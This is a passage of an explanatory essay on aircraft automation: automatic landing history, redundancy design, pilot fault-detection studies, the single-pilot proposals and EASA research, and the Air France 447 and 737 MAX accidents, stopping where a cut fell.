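At the end of the Second World War, the British government combined two research teams into the Blind Landing Experimental Unit. Britain particularly needed its work because winter fog could close London's Heathrow airport for days. The unit first connected ILS signals to an autopilot. Ferrier explains that the beams became unreliable below about 200 feet because nearby buildings reflected them, so a pilot would have had to fly the last part by hand, where the fog made that hardest. The researchers concluded that automating the whole landing would be safer.

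They got around the unreliable beams by dividing the descent into three stages. The autopilot followed the glideslope to about 200 feet. It then stopped using the beam and held the aircraft's attitude and speed, relying on the steady path it had established. At about 70 feet the autothrottle began to reduce power, and the autopilot started the flare. The team demonstrated the system on a small De Havilland Devon in 1950. In 1959 John Charnley, then head of the unit, used its statistics to argue that the system could land in weather that prevented a pilot from landing, and that it landed more precisely than a pilot.

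American engineers were less willing to give a new machine control at such a critical point. In 1961 the FAA was working on a system of small radio beacons along both sides of the runway. A cockpit screen would use them to draw the runway's outline, and the pilot would land by watching the screen. The British unit had considered the same approach and rejected it because it expected the pilot's workload to be much higher and the picture to give too little information. Ferrier adds that such a screen would probably have conveyed depth poorly, and that pilots might have become disoriented when they looked up from it to the real runway.

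The FAA then sent a Douglas DC-7 to the British unit's airfield at Bedford for a three-month trial. The results convinced the agency that full automation worked and was safe, though it continued with its own method for some time. The trial showed only that the British system could land an aircraft reliably. It did not compare the two methods, so it could not show that a pilot with good enough information would do worse.

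British European Airways introduced automatic landing gradually on its three-engined Trident. In an early stage called "auto-flare", the autopilot controlled only pitch during the landing, and a pilot steered by hand. The first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight took place in 1965, on a Trident flying from Paris to Heathrow. Ferrier gives the date as 6 October, and others give 10 June. The Caravelle, a French airliner, was certified for Category III landings by 1968, and the Trident followed in 1972.

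The early Tridents sometimes landed hard. In the 1970s inspectors found fatigue cracks in the wing spars of some of them, and British European Airways scrapped the affected aircraft instead of repairing them.

### One fatal accident in ten million landings

British regulators set a target of no more than one fatal accident caused by automatic landing per ten million landings, whereas the one-in-a-billion limit is per flight hour.

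A single autopilot could hardly meet it. Suppose an autopilot fails once in every 1,000 hours, and that a failure during the last 17 seconds, from 200 feet down, always causes a crash in fog. The chance of such a failure on any one landing is:

17 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1 in 210,000

That is nearly 50 times worse than the target. A second autopilot makes the failure detectable, because the two disagree, but a simple comparison can't show which is wrong, so the equipment can only disconnect. Engineers call this design fail-passive. After a single failure the aircraft does not swerve or pitch sharply, but the automatic landing ends and the pilots must take over. Crews using a fail-passive system therefore keep a decision height, often 50 feet, at which they must see enough to finish the landing by hand if necessary.

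A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a failure. The Trident did this with three channels. If one disagreed with the other two, they overrode and disconnected it. The Vickers VC10 and later Concorde used two pairs of channels instead. Each pair compared its two channels and disconnected if they disagreed, leaving the other pair to continue.

If three independent channels were each as unreliable as the one above, the chance of two failing in the same 17 seconds would be about one in 15 billion. Designers can't rely on that figure, because real channels aren't fully independent. They may share a design error, and they all follow the same radio beam. Category III landings therefore also have requirements for the airport's transmitters, the controllers and the crew.

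Fail-operational landings often use an alert height, commonly 100 or 200 feet, instead of a decision height. If part of the redundant equipment fails above the alert height, the crew go around, and if it fails below, the remaining equipment finishes the landing. The pilots have to judge whether the equipment is in good enough condition to land without their seeing the runway, rather than whether they can see it.

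### How well pilots notice a fault

The value of a pilot watching an automatic landing depends on whether the pilot notices a fault in time. Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues tested this for the FAA in 1967, before airlines were using Category III landings, and reported the results in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance With Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (1968). Eighteen experienced pilots, most of them from US airlines, flew 702 approaches, each with at least one failure, in a Boeing 707 simulator that had frosted windows.

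In active failures, the autopilot slowly pushed the controls in the wrong direction, and the pilots missed 5 of 216. In passive failures, the autopilot stopped responding to its pitch or roll signals and the aircraft carried on much as before. The pilots missed 39 of 216 of these.

Warnings greatly reduced the number of passive failures that pilots missed, but only when they named the failed part. Pilots missed 21 of 72 failures with only the ordinary instrument flags, 16 with a general caution light, and 2 with a panel that also named the failed part. Without a warning, the pilots who did respond took 15.7 seconds on average, while the aircraft descended 146 feet. With the full panel they took 8.4 seconds, including five seconds for the warning equipment itself, and the aircraft descended 80 feet. If a fault began at 100 feet, an aircraft that descended 146 feet before the pilot responded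 would reach the ground first.

On 54 approaches the autopilot failed to begin the flare at 50 feet, and the only sign was that a green light did not come on. The pilots missed 37 of these failures. The aircraft hit the runway at an average of 464 feet per minute, above the study's limit of 360. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that there was not enough time between 100 feet and landing for any complicated decision. They argued that the equipment would have to detect faults that pilots could not detect in time.

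These pilots were watching for failures, because they soon realised that every approach would include one. A crew that has seen hundreds of good landings might do worse. On the other hand, each pilot flew without a second pilot's help and had much poorer displays than modern ones. Current automatic landing systems also monitor themselves, roughly as the study recommended.

NASA's *Comparison of Pilots' Situational Awareness While Monitoring Autoland Approaches* (Kramer and Busquets, 2000) later tested how much the display matters. Eight airline pilots watched simulated automatic approaches on four kinds of display, pressing one button when something worried them and another to go around. When the aircraft lost the localizer signal, warning flags appeared and the pilots reacted within a few seconds on every display. Reaction times on the best and worst displays differed by 1.9 seconds, during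 which the aircraft descended about 23 feet.

Slower faults were harder to see. In one scenario, the autopilot began to drift above and below the glideslope at 580 feet, a little farther each time. With three of the displays, pilots took about 23 seconds to register concern. With the fourth, which compressed a wide view into a small instrument, they took 3.6 seconds longer to register concern and 5.2 seconds longer to go around. In another scenario, the navigation system placed the runway 75 feet to one side of its true position. Pilots with a large pictorial display noticed about 30 seconds earlier, and about 373 feet higher, than pilots with a conventional layout.

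The pilots had practised these faults the day before, so their times are probably better than a surprised crew would manage. Still, in both studies pilots were reasonably good at responding to a clear warning and much worse at noticing that an automatic system had stopped working or was drifting without warning. Keeping a pilot as supervisor helps most when the equipment reports its own faults.

### Landing by hand in fog

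Another way to deal with fog is to give pilots better information and let them keep flying. A head-up display is a transparent screen in front of the pilot's eyes that shows speed, height, path and steering guidance over the view outside. The symbols appear far away, so the pilot can see them and the runway without refocusing. Computers work out where the aircraft should go, and the pilot follows a guidance symbol by hand through the approach and flare. In 1989 Alaska Airlines used a head-up display on a Boeing 727 to become the first airline to land a passenger jet by hand in Category III weather. The display also costs much less to fit than a full automatic landing system.

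David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defends having pilots land with a head-up display in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He disputes the assumption that technology progresses by steadily removing people. A head-up display uses sophisticated computing to make a pilot more capable, and he considers it no less advanced than a system that lands the aircraft itself. The pilot is already controlling the aircraft when something goes wrong, and doesn't have to work out what an autopilot was doing before taking over. This is close to what the FAA wanted in 1961, and the newer display solves some of the problems the British had found in the earlier one.

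Newton and colleagues cite a Flight Safety Foundation review of 983 accidents from 1995 to 2007, which estimated that a head-up display might have prevented 38% of the accidents and 69% of those that occurred during takeoff or landing. These estimates are judgements made afterwards about what a pilot with better information would have done, so they are less reliable than a controlled comparison.

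The simulator results of Vreuls and colleagues count against the claim that pilots notice more when they are flying. Pilots missed 2 of 216 failures in their displays when the autopilot was fully in control, 24 when they controlled pitch by hand, and 34 when they controlled roll. Flying used up the attention they needed for checking. This was not a clean test of Mindell's argument, because the pilots had taken manual control only after an earlier failure and had no head-up display. But it does show that steering by hand can make a person worse at supervising everything else.

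Newton and colleagues had 24 crews of two captains fly approaches by hand in a Boeing 737 simulator, using either a head-up display or one of two kinds of head-worn display. In 144 approaches, something was on the runway that should not have been there. The pilot flying landed in 13 of them, nearly always because they had not seen it. With the head-up display, the pilot landed in 3 of 48 such approaches. The researchers had told the other pilot not to call out problems, so a normal crew would probably catch more.

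Seven of the 24 crews (29%) landed the first time they met an obstructed runway. On later occasions, when they knew it could happen, crews landed 6 times out of 120 (5%). Experiments in which pilots expect trouble can therefore make both supervision and hand flying look safer than they are.

In another 144 approaches, with a visual range of only 600 feet, the steering guidance failed. Pilots who went around pressed the go-around button about three seconds after the failure on average. This was far quicker than the 15.7 seconds for an unannounced passive failure in 1967, but the failures and aircraft were too different for a direct comparison. In 40 of the approaches, the pilots landed despite instructions to go around. Most had noticed the failure but continued because the runway lights had come into view. Their choice, made within a few seconds of the ground, may have been sensible.

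### What the crew still decide

With automatic landing, the crew's most important decision often comes before the approach begins. They must check that the reported visibility and wind are within limits, and that the aircraft, airport and crew are qualified for the category of approach. They have several minutes to do this, and can wait or fly to another airport.

Pilots can still go around during the approach. They press a switch, and on most airliners with automatic landing, the autopilot can then fly the climb. The older simulator studies of autopilots and emergencies supported this division, in which the person decides and the machine carries out the decision. Pilots can normally go around even after the wheels touch, until they select reverse thrust.

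An aircraft also loses height when it goes around, because it doesn't begin to climb at once. Vreuls and colleagues recorded 203 go-arounds, most of them by pilots who were already flying partly by hand. The aircraft lost an average of 37 feet between the pilot's response and the lowest point. Nineteen came within 20 feet of the ground, and two hit it after their pilots decided to go around at 20 feet. An aircraft may therefore touch down before it climbs if the pilot goes around late.

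The crew can disconnect the autopilot and land by hand, but in thick fog this is seldom a good choice. In the same experiment, 70% of automatic landings met all the researchers' standards for a good touchdown, compared with 17% when the pilot controlled pitch on instruments and 6% when the pilot controlled roll. These pilots had already dealt with a failure and were landing in shifting wind, so the figures exaggerate the gap. Even so, a pilot who can't see the runway usually has more reason to disconnect to climb away than to land.

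Some decisions don't really belong to the crew, even though the crew is responsible for the flight. In the worst visibility, pilots can't see whether another aircraft is on the runway, and an ordinary automatic landing system doesn't check for one, so they depend on controllers to keep the runway clear.

Vreuls and colleagues asked the pilots whether they would prefer a system that made the decision for them or one that told them only what had failed. Twelve of the 22 wanted to make the decision themselves. But several said that close to the ground they would rather have a simple instruction to abandon the landing. One wrote that a malfunction there "does not leave enough time for ground school prior to runway contact".

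## Cruise, and the proposal to fly it with one pilot

Cruise best fits the common account of autopilots. The autopilot flies for hours while the pilots talk to controllers, watch the fuel and weather, and check the aircraft's systems. If cruise is routine, an airliner may need only one pilot at the controls until the descent. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot would fly during cruise while the other slept, and both would be on duty for takeoff and landing. Single-pilot operations (SiPOs) would go further, leaving one pilot in charge for the whole flight.

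eMCO depends on knowing in advance that a stretch of cruise will be uneventful, and on getting the second pilot back in time when it isn't.

### Why manufacturers want it

Regulators limit how long a crew may work, so long flights carry a third and sometimes a fourth pilot, and the pilots rest in turns. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots could rest in turns without the extra pilots. Airlines already use a limited version of this, called controlled rest. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes eMCO segments of 120 to 150 minutes.

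A crew could begin a segment only if the autopilot was engaged, there was no serious failure, and no bad weather or closed airspace was expected ahead. The pilots would first review the state of the aircraft and the route. If conditions changed, the pilot flying would end the segment and wake the other pilot.

Manufacturers argue that the automation in current cockpits, combined with new equipment, procedures and training, can make cruise with one pilot safe. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists seven design aims that Airbus presented in 2022. They include dealing with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, simplifying the cockpit, giving more help with failures and allowing a safe toilet break. Airbus also intended to preserve the pilot's role and responsibilities.

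The commercial benefit of eMCO depends on the rules about working hours. Zon and Roelen found that eMCO would leave most airline costs unchanged unless regulators also let crews of two work longer, and they saw no sign of such a change. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training. The study defined eMCO as a way to extend flight time by letting a minimum crew rest on board, but if the limits on working hours stay as they are, airlines will still need extra pilots on their longest flights.

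### How researchers tested the idea

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a group that included the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, to study whether eMCO could be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty throughout. The group reviewed the literature, interviewed companies, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in two simulators. Zon and Roelen then considered how a lone pilot would handle about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a fire.

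The subject was politically sensitive. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that Airbus, Dassault and Embraer joined the consultation group, along with two pilots' groups, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. EASA decided that the project should not take part in public events.

### Deciding alone

When two pilots are on duty, each checks what the other does. If a controller gives a new heading, one pilot can repeat it correctly and still set the wrong number in the autopilot, and the other may notice. Zon and Roelen call this cross-checking a cornerstone of flying with two pilots. They expected equipment to take over only some of the predictable checks. A lone pilot would have to do the rest, and someone who has misread a weather report may misread it the same way when checking it.

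In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, and each crew flew two scenarios. The captain left the cockpit to "rest", and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. After the pilot flying called for help, the captain was supposed to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, to allow for the effects of waking up.

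In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill off Portugal on a flight to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew reported dizziness after 10 minutes, unconsciousness after 20 and an improvement after 30. At about 35 minutes, they reported that a doctor wanted the aircraft to land as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the wind was closing Lisbon, the most obvious airport for a diversion. Four pilots called the captain back after the first or second message, and five waited for the last.

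One of the pilots who waited turned towards Lisbon, having missed the notice that it had closed. The pilot noticed the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain, who had since returned, and the crew went to Faro instead. The error would have wasted only a few minutes, but it could have mattered more if the crew had found it during the approach. The captain helped partly because the other pilot had to explain the plan to them.

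In the second scenario, one hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic, and another failed as the captain sat down again. All nine lone pilots carried out the failure checklists correctly. But their median rating of mental demand while working alone was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario, and two gave the maximum. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because this set off another warning.

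In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later changed 4 of those choices. Not every change corrected a mistake. One crew switched to an airport with a longer runway and better weather. Niedermeier and Buch didn't test the same scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the results don't show how often an ordinary crew would make the same errors. The captains hadn't really slept, and everyone knew the rest would end early.

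The pilots also had trouble with who should decide. A captain remains pilot in command while asleep, and the captains said they would always want to take part in choosing a diversion because they answer for the flight. One first officer agreed that the choice was not a first officer's to make, but found 15 minutes a long time to wait for the captain. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the waiting rule and began to help early. A pilot flying alone must either lose time waiting for the captain or make a decision the captain will have to answer for. This resembles the double bind Woods described, in which people are responsible for outcomes they can't control.

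Almost all the pilots also mentioned the pressure not to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without good reason. If airlines used eMCO to fly longer routes with two pilots, ending a rest early could leave the crew without enough permitted hours to reach the destination. The lone pilot would then have a reason to put off waking the other while the situation was still unclear, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

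### Waking the other pilot

People think less clearly for a while after waking, a state known as sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen concluded from earlier research that it can last up to 35 minutes. If a pilot needed all of that time to recover, a 150-minute segment would leave at most 115 minutes for sleep, and falling asleep and a briefing would shorten that further. In an emergency, the crew might have only one fully alert pilot for the first half hour.

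Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, let pilots actually sleep. Five crews arrived at an A320 simulator in Braunschweig at 3 a.m., after about three and a half hours' sleep. Later that morning the first officers slept in their cockpit seats while the captains flew alone. Two crews completed the planned two-and-a-half-hour segment and had an engine fire 40 minutes later. The other three crews learned after 67 minutes that their destination had closed. Each captain woke the first officer, and the engine fire began about four minutes after the first officer awoke.

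The crews with a newly woken pilot were about as quick at the urgent steps as the other crews. They pressed the button that isolates the burning engine after 1.0 minutes on average, compared with 0.9, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

This was a weak test of sleep inertia, which usually affects accuracy more than speed. The woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had also been in light sleep, which is easier to recover from. Fischer and colleagues planned for ten crews to fly both versions but found only five in ten months, too few for statistical tests.

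The captains who were meant to stay awake may have been a bigger worry. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had started the day short of sleep and were not allowed coffee or food, so a crew on a real flight might cope better. The study also had no ordinary two-pilot crew for comparison. Still, the result fits the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited.

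Some emergencies leave no time to wake a sleeping pilot. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask. Zon and Roelen assumed that an aircraft approved for eMCO would descend automatically, but could not tell whether the sleeping pilot would get the mask on.

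### Noticing that the lone pilot is ill

In February 2024 the captain of a Lufthansa A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville left the cockpit to use the toilet, and the first officer lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with no pilot in control, until the first officer recovered enough to open the door. The autopilot kept the aircraft safe, but no system on board alerted the captain that the first officer had lost consciousness.

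In a 1971 simulation that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that the colleague beside them was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen argue that any replacement for the second pilot should be as good at detecting incapacitation.

Complete medical incapacitation is rare. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. Regulators wrote their one-in-a-billion limit for equipment failures. If they applied it to this hazard, and every undetected case ended in a crash, the arrangements for detecting incapacitation and waking the other pilot could fail no more than about once in 450 times. Assuming a crash every time is too harsh for cruise, where the autopilot can keep flying for hours, but more realistic near the ground. This difference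 is a good argument for treating cruise separately.

Partial impairment is probably much more common. Pilots who answered a survey for the study reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, and they mentioned fatigue most often. The survey drew 6,300 usable responses, but the rate is only a rough guide because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation and pilots' unions helped distribute it.

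Zon and Roelen found no device that could monitor a pilot as well as a colleague can. Cameras can measure how far the eyelids are closed, but glasses and changing light may interfere. Pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. A button the pilot must press at intervals, like the one used on trains, could give false alarms and interrupt other work. Software might detect illogical commands, but in cruise a healthy pilot may give no commands for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot about every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

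The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, and some medical conditions shorten that. Zon and Roelen would treat a pilot who couldn't wait as incapacitated, which would leave the flight to someone who had just woken up.

### One pilot for the whole flight

Single pilots already fly many small commercial aircraft and some business jets. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Regulators accept more risk in small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in an accident.

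Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US figures from the 1980s that suggest how much the second pilot matters. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of incapacitation, with 32 deaths, all on aircraft flown by one pilot. Scheduled airline flights had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. These figures come from accident data, which may leave out lone pilots who fell ill but landed safely.

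Researchers have considered replacing the second pilot with a trained member of the cabin crew, with more automation, or with an operator on the ground who supervises several flights and helps when needed. Keeping cabin crew proficient would be difficult. A ground operator would need a secure and reliable link to the aircraft, and might be as bored as the pilot and then face a sudden rise in workload.

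Because the pilot could collapse at any moment, including during takeoff, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mainly decide what to do when something unforeseen happened. This is an extreme form of the common account, with the machine flying every phase and the human keeping only the hardest decisions. It is also close to what Bainbridge warned about, and there would be no second pilot to notice if the first had stopped checking the automation carefully or made a bad decision.

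### The dispute over crew size

Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. In 2023 the European and international associations joined the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main North American union, in a campaign to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck. Unions have jobs to protect, but the study supports several of their arguments. In a medical paper on ALPA's website, Simons and Maher (2025) add that data from long flights with extra pilots can't be used to predict how eMCO would affect alertness, because two pilots normally remain on duty on those flights while the others rest. Pilots in the A320 experiment also feared that novices would have fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues.

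Manufacturers can reply that the simulators lacked the equipment they intend to build. They told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, but not how, so nobody on the project could judge whether the monitoring would work. The A350 results also give the manufacturers some support. Crews said the aircraft's warnings and checklists made the hydraulic failures manageable, and that the same scenario would have been far harder on older Airbus types. Several pilots asked for a system that would suggest diversion airports, taking account of weather and landing distance. Such a system might have caught the Lisbon error.

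Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that "an equivalent level of safety" between eMCO and normal crews could not currently be demonstrated. They did not find that eMCO was more dangerous, and they studied too few crews to measure the difference. But those who want to remove a safeguard have to show that its replacement works, and the manufacturers had not done so.

EASA said it had expected this result, and that cockpits would have to change before it could explore smaller crews. Its 2025 safety plan kept the two-pilot requirement and directed rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for crews of two. In the longer term EASA is interested in a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' performance and alertness, but the equipment would first have to be proven on two-pilot flights. If it makes those flights safer, a lone pilot will have to match a higher standard.

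## Anomalies, and how control is handed back to the pilots

Pilots take control back from the autopilot on almost every flight. One of them presses a button on the control column or sidestick, a warning sounds to confirm that the autopilot is off, and that pilot lands by hand. The pilots choose when this happens and know how the aircraft is flying. In an anomaly, the autopilot may disconnect by itself, and the pilots have to fly the aircraft while they work out why.

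### Why an autopilot disconnects

An autopilot needs reliable measurements of speed, altitude and attitude, which is the angle of the nose and wings to the horizon. Airliners carry several sets of sensors so that computers can compare their readings. On the Airbus A330, three units calculate speed and altitude from air pressure, and three more measure attitude and movement. The 2012 report on the loss of Air France flight 447 by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, explains how the autopilot uses these units. As on the Trident, the computers ignore a unit that disagrees with the other two. The autopilot needs at least two good units of each kind, so it disconnects if all three speeds disagree.

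An autopilot may also disconnect when the aircraft goes beyond the conditions the autopilot was designed for. On Airbus fly-by-wire types, it disconnects when the aircraft banks more than 45 degrees. On some aircraft, it disconnects when the wing is close to stalling. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep and it loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

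In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the autopilot disconnected, handing over control when something was already wrong, as Bainbridge had warned. The crew pulled back on the controls and overrode an automatic system that had activated to lower the nose, which *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of trainee pilots, cites as a typical error under surprise. Fifty people died in the crash.

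Pilots can also disconnect an autopilot by accident, since a firm push or pull on the controls will do it on many types. Manufacturers therefore make disconnection hard to miss. On the A330, the crew hear a sound like a cavalry charge and see a red message and a warning light. Some older autopilots gave much less warning of changes. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami were trying to find out why a landing gear light had not come on. Somebody apparently nudged the control column, which stopped the autopilot from holding altitude but did not switch it off. The aircraft descended slowly and crashed in the Everglades, and 101 people died.

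### When the controls themselves change

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers use rules, called control laws, to turn stick movements into surface movements. The A330 usually flies in normal law, and drops to a simpler law when its computers lose information they need.

| Control law | Moving the stick forward or back | Moving the stick sideways | Protections |
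|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands how sharply the flight path curves up or down | Commands a rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, speed, load on the structure and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Same as normal | Same as normal | Fewer |
| Alternate 2 | Same as normal | Moves the surfaces on the wings directly | Fewer |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces on the tail directly | Moves the surfaces on the wings directly | None |

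In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate or direct law it can, and the only protection is a warning to the pilots.

The flight control computers normally use the middle one of the three measured speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the other two. If those two then disagree, the computers switch to alternate 2 law. They also switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which is hardly possible for an airliner in cruise. A sensor fault can therefore disconnect the autopilot, change how the aircraft responds to the stick and remove the protection against stalling, all within a few seconds.

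The BEA set out what a crew needs to cope with a sudden anomaly. The signs have to be noticeable enough to interrupt the pilots, and the pilots have to believe them. The pilots must be able to identify the problem very quickly from the displays, or training must make up for what the displays leave out. They must have practised the first actions until they are automatic. Nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different response.

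### The first minute of Air France 447

Air France 447, an A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in the early hours of 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. It was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, in an area of storm clouds. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about ten minutes earlier, and two first officers were at the controls. The pilot flying had 2,936 flight hours, and the pilot monitoring had 6,547.

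An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, which are small forward-facing tubes. Ice crystals probably collected in the probes faster than the heaters could clear them. Blockages like this usually last only a minute or two. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders.

| Seconds after disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
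| 0 | The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust. The aircraft began to roll right. | The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and moved the stick back and to the left. |
| 3 | The speed on the left display became wrong. It dropped from about 275 knots to 60. | |
| 5 | The stall warning sounded briefly. The thrust locked at its existing setting. | The pilot monitoring asked "What is that?", perhaps about the warning. |
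| 11 | The nose was rising towards 11 degrees. | The pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds" and mentioned alternate law. The pilot flying was moving the stick from side to side, almost to its limits. |
| 13 to 20 | Fault messages replaced one another on the screen. The aircraft was climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute. | The pilot monitoring read the messages out in no clear order. |
| 20 to 31 | The aircraft neared 37,000 feet. | The pilot monitoring said they were climbing and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
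| 31 | The speed on the left display became correct again, at 223 knots. | |
| 42 | The flight director's steering bars had reappeared, now set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. | The pilot flying reduced thrust slightly. |
| 46 | The stall warning sounded again, and continued for 54 seconds. | The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled back. The pilot monitoring was calling the captain. |
| About 60 | The aircraft reached its highest point, about 38,000 feet, at 185 knots. | The pilot flying was still pulling back. |

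The captain came back 97 seconds after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and its angle of attack was more than 40 degrees. It hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

The climb used up the aircraft's speed. It had been moving through the air at roughly 460 knots, or 237 metres per second, and it gained about 3,000 feet, or 914 metres. If thrust had exactly balanced drag, the energy for that height would all have come from speed:

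√(237² − 2 × 9.8 × 914) ≈ 196 metres per second, or 380 knots

That is a loss of 80 knots. The actual loss was greater, because a higher angle of attack adds drag and the locked thrust was too low for level flight.

In cruise, the A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the point where the stall warning sounds. Each extra degree corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, compared with 5 knots near takeoff or landing. The two first officers had practised stalls in a simulator only at low altitude.

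### What the crew did not recognise

The crew took over at once, so a slow takeover did not cause the accident. They did not understand the situation, and the aircraft gave them poor help. Its computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but no message reported this. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots fear they were flying too fast.

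Airbus and Air France had a procedure for unreliable speed, in which the crew switch off the remaining automatic functions, set the nose and thrust to values from a table, and keep the aircraft level until the speed readings return. Both pilots noticed the loss of speed information, but neither called for the procedure. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulators had treated it as a safeguard, but the BEA compared 17 other events in similar conditions and found that crews had rarely used it. Some had trouble choosing a procedure among so many warnings, and others saw no need for one. Those crews survived to report what had happened, so handing control back does not usually end in disaster.

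Neither first officer mentioned the stall warning, even during the 54 seconds when it sounded continuously. The BEA offered several explanations. The alarm for leaving the assigned altitude had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The first stall warnings had been so brief that they could seem false, and many crews in the other 17 events had also thought their stall warnings were inconsistent with the situation. The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, as in normal law. He may also have thought the stalled aircraft was shaking because it was going too fast.

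Later the stall warning became misleading. To avoid false alarms, the A330's computers disregarded angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deep stall. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

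The pilot monitoring might have caught the mistake, but on an Airbus one pilot can't easily see how the other is moving a sidestick. The division of work also left nobody to check the flying, because the pilot monitoring was busy diagnosing the problem from the fault messages.

### Modes that change unnoticed

The flight director may also have misled the pilot flying. Its bars disappeared when the measured airspeeds disagreed and returned automatically when two agreed again. Before the failure, they had guided the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude. When they returned, the flight director was in vertical speed mode, with a target that called for a climb. The annunciator showed the change, but neither pilot read it out. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing they would keep the aircraft at its cruising level.

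Mode confusion continued to cause accidents after the two Billings described, near Frankfurt and at Bangalore. In 1992 an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The same knob set either the angle or the vertical speed, depending on the mode, and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would have been about 880 feet per minute.

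In 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco on a clear day with its engines at idle. The crew expected the autothrottle to keep the speed up, but an earlier mode selection and a movement of the thrust levers had left it in a mode that did not control speed. The aircraft slowed to 103 knots instead of the intended 137 and hit the sea wall in front of the runway, killing three people.

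A wrong mode may give no warning. At Strasbourg and San Francisco, the automation was doing what its mode called for, so no failure alarm sounded and no disconnection prompted the pilots to take over. They had to notice that a small label did not match what the aircraft was doing. On Air France 447, by contrast, some of the warnings were noticeable but hard to interpret.

### A design that counted on the pilots

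The A330's autopilot stopped working when its sensors disagreed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software kept acting on a sensor that was wrong.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, explains how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the reading from an angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, the software tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop this with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after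 they released the switches.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare the two, so a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

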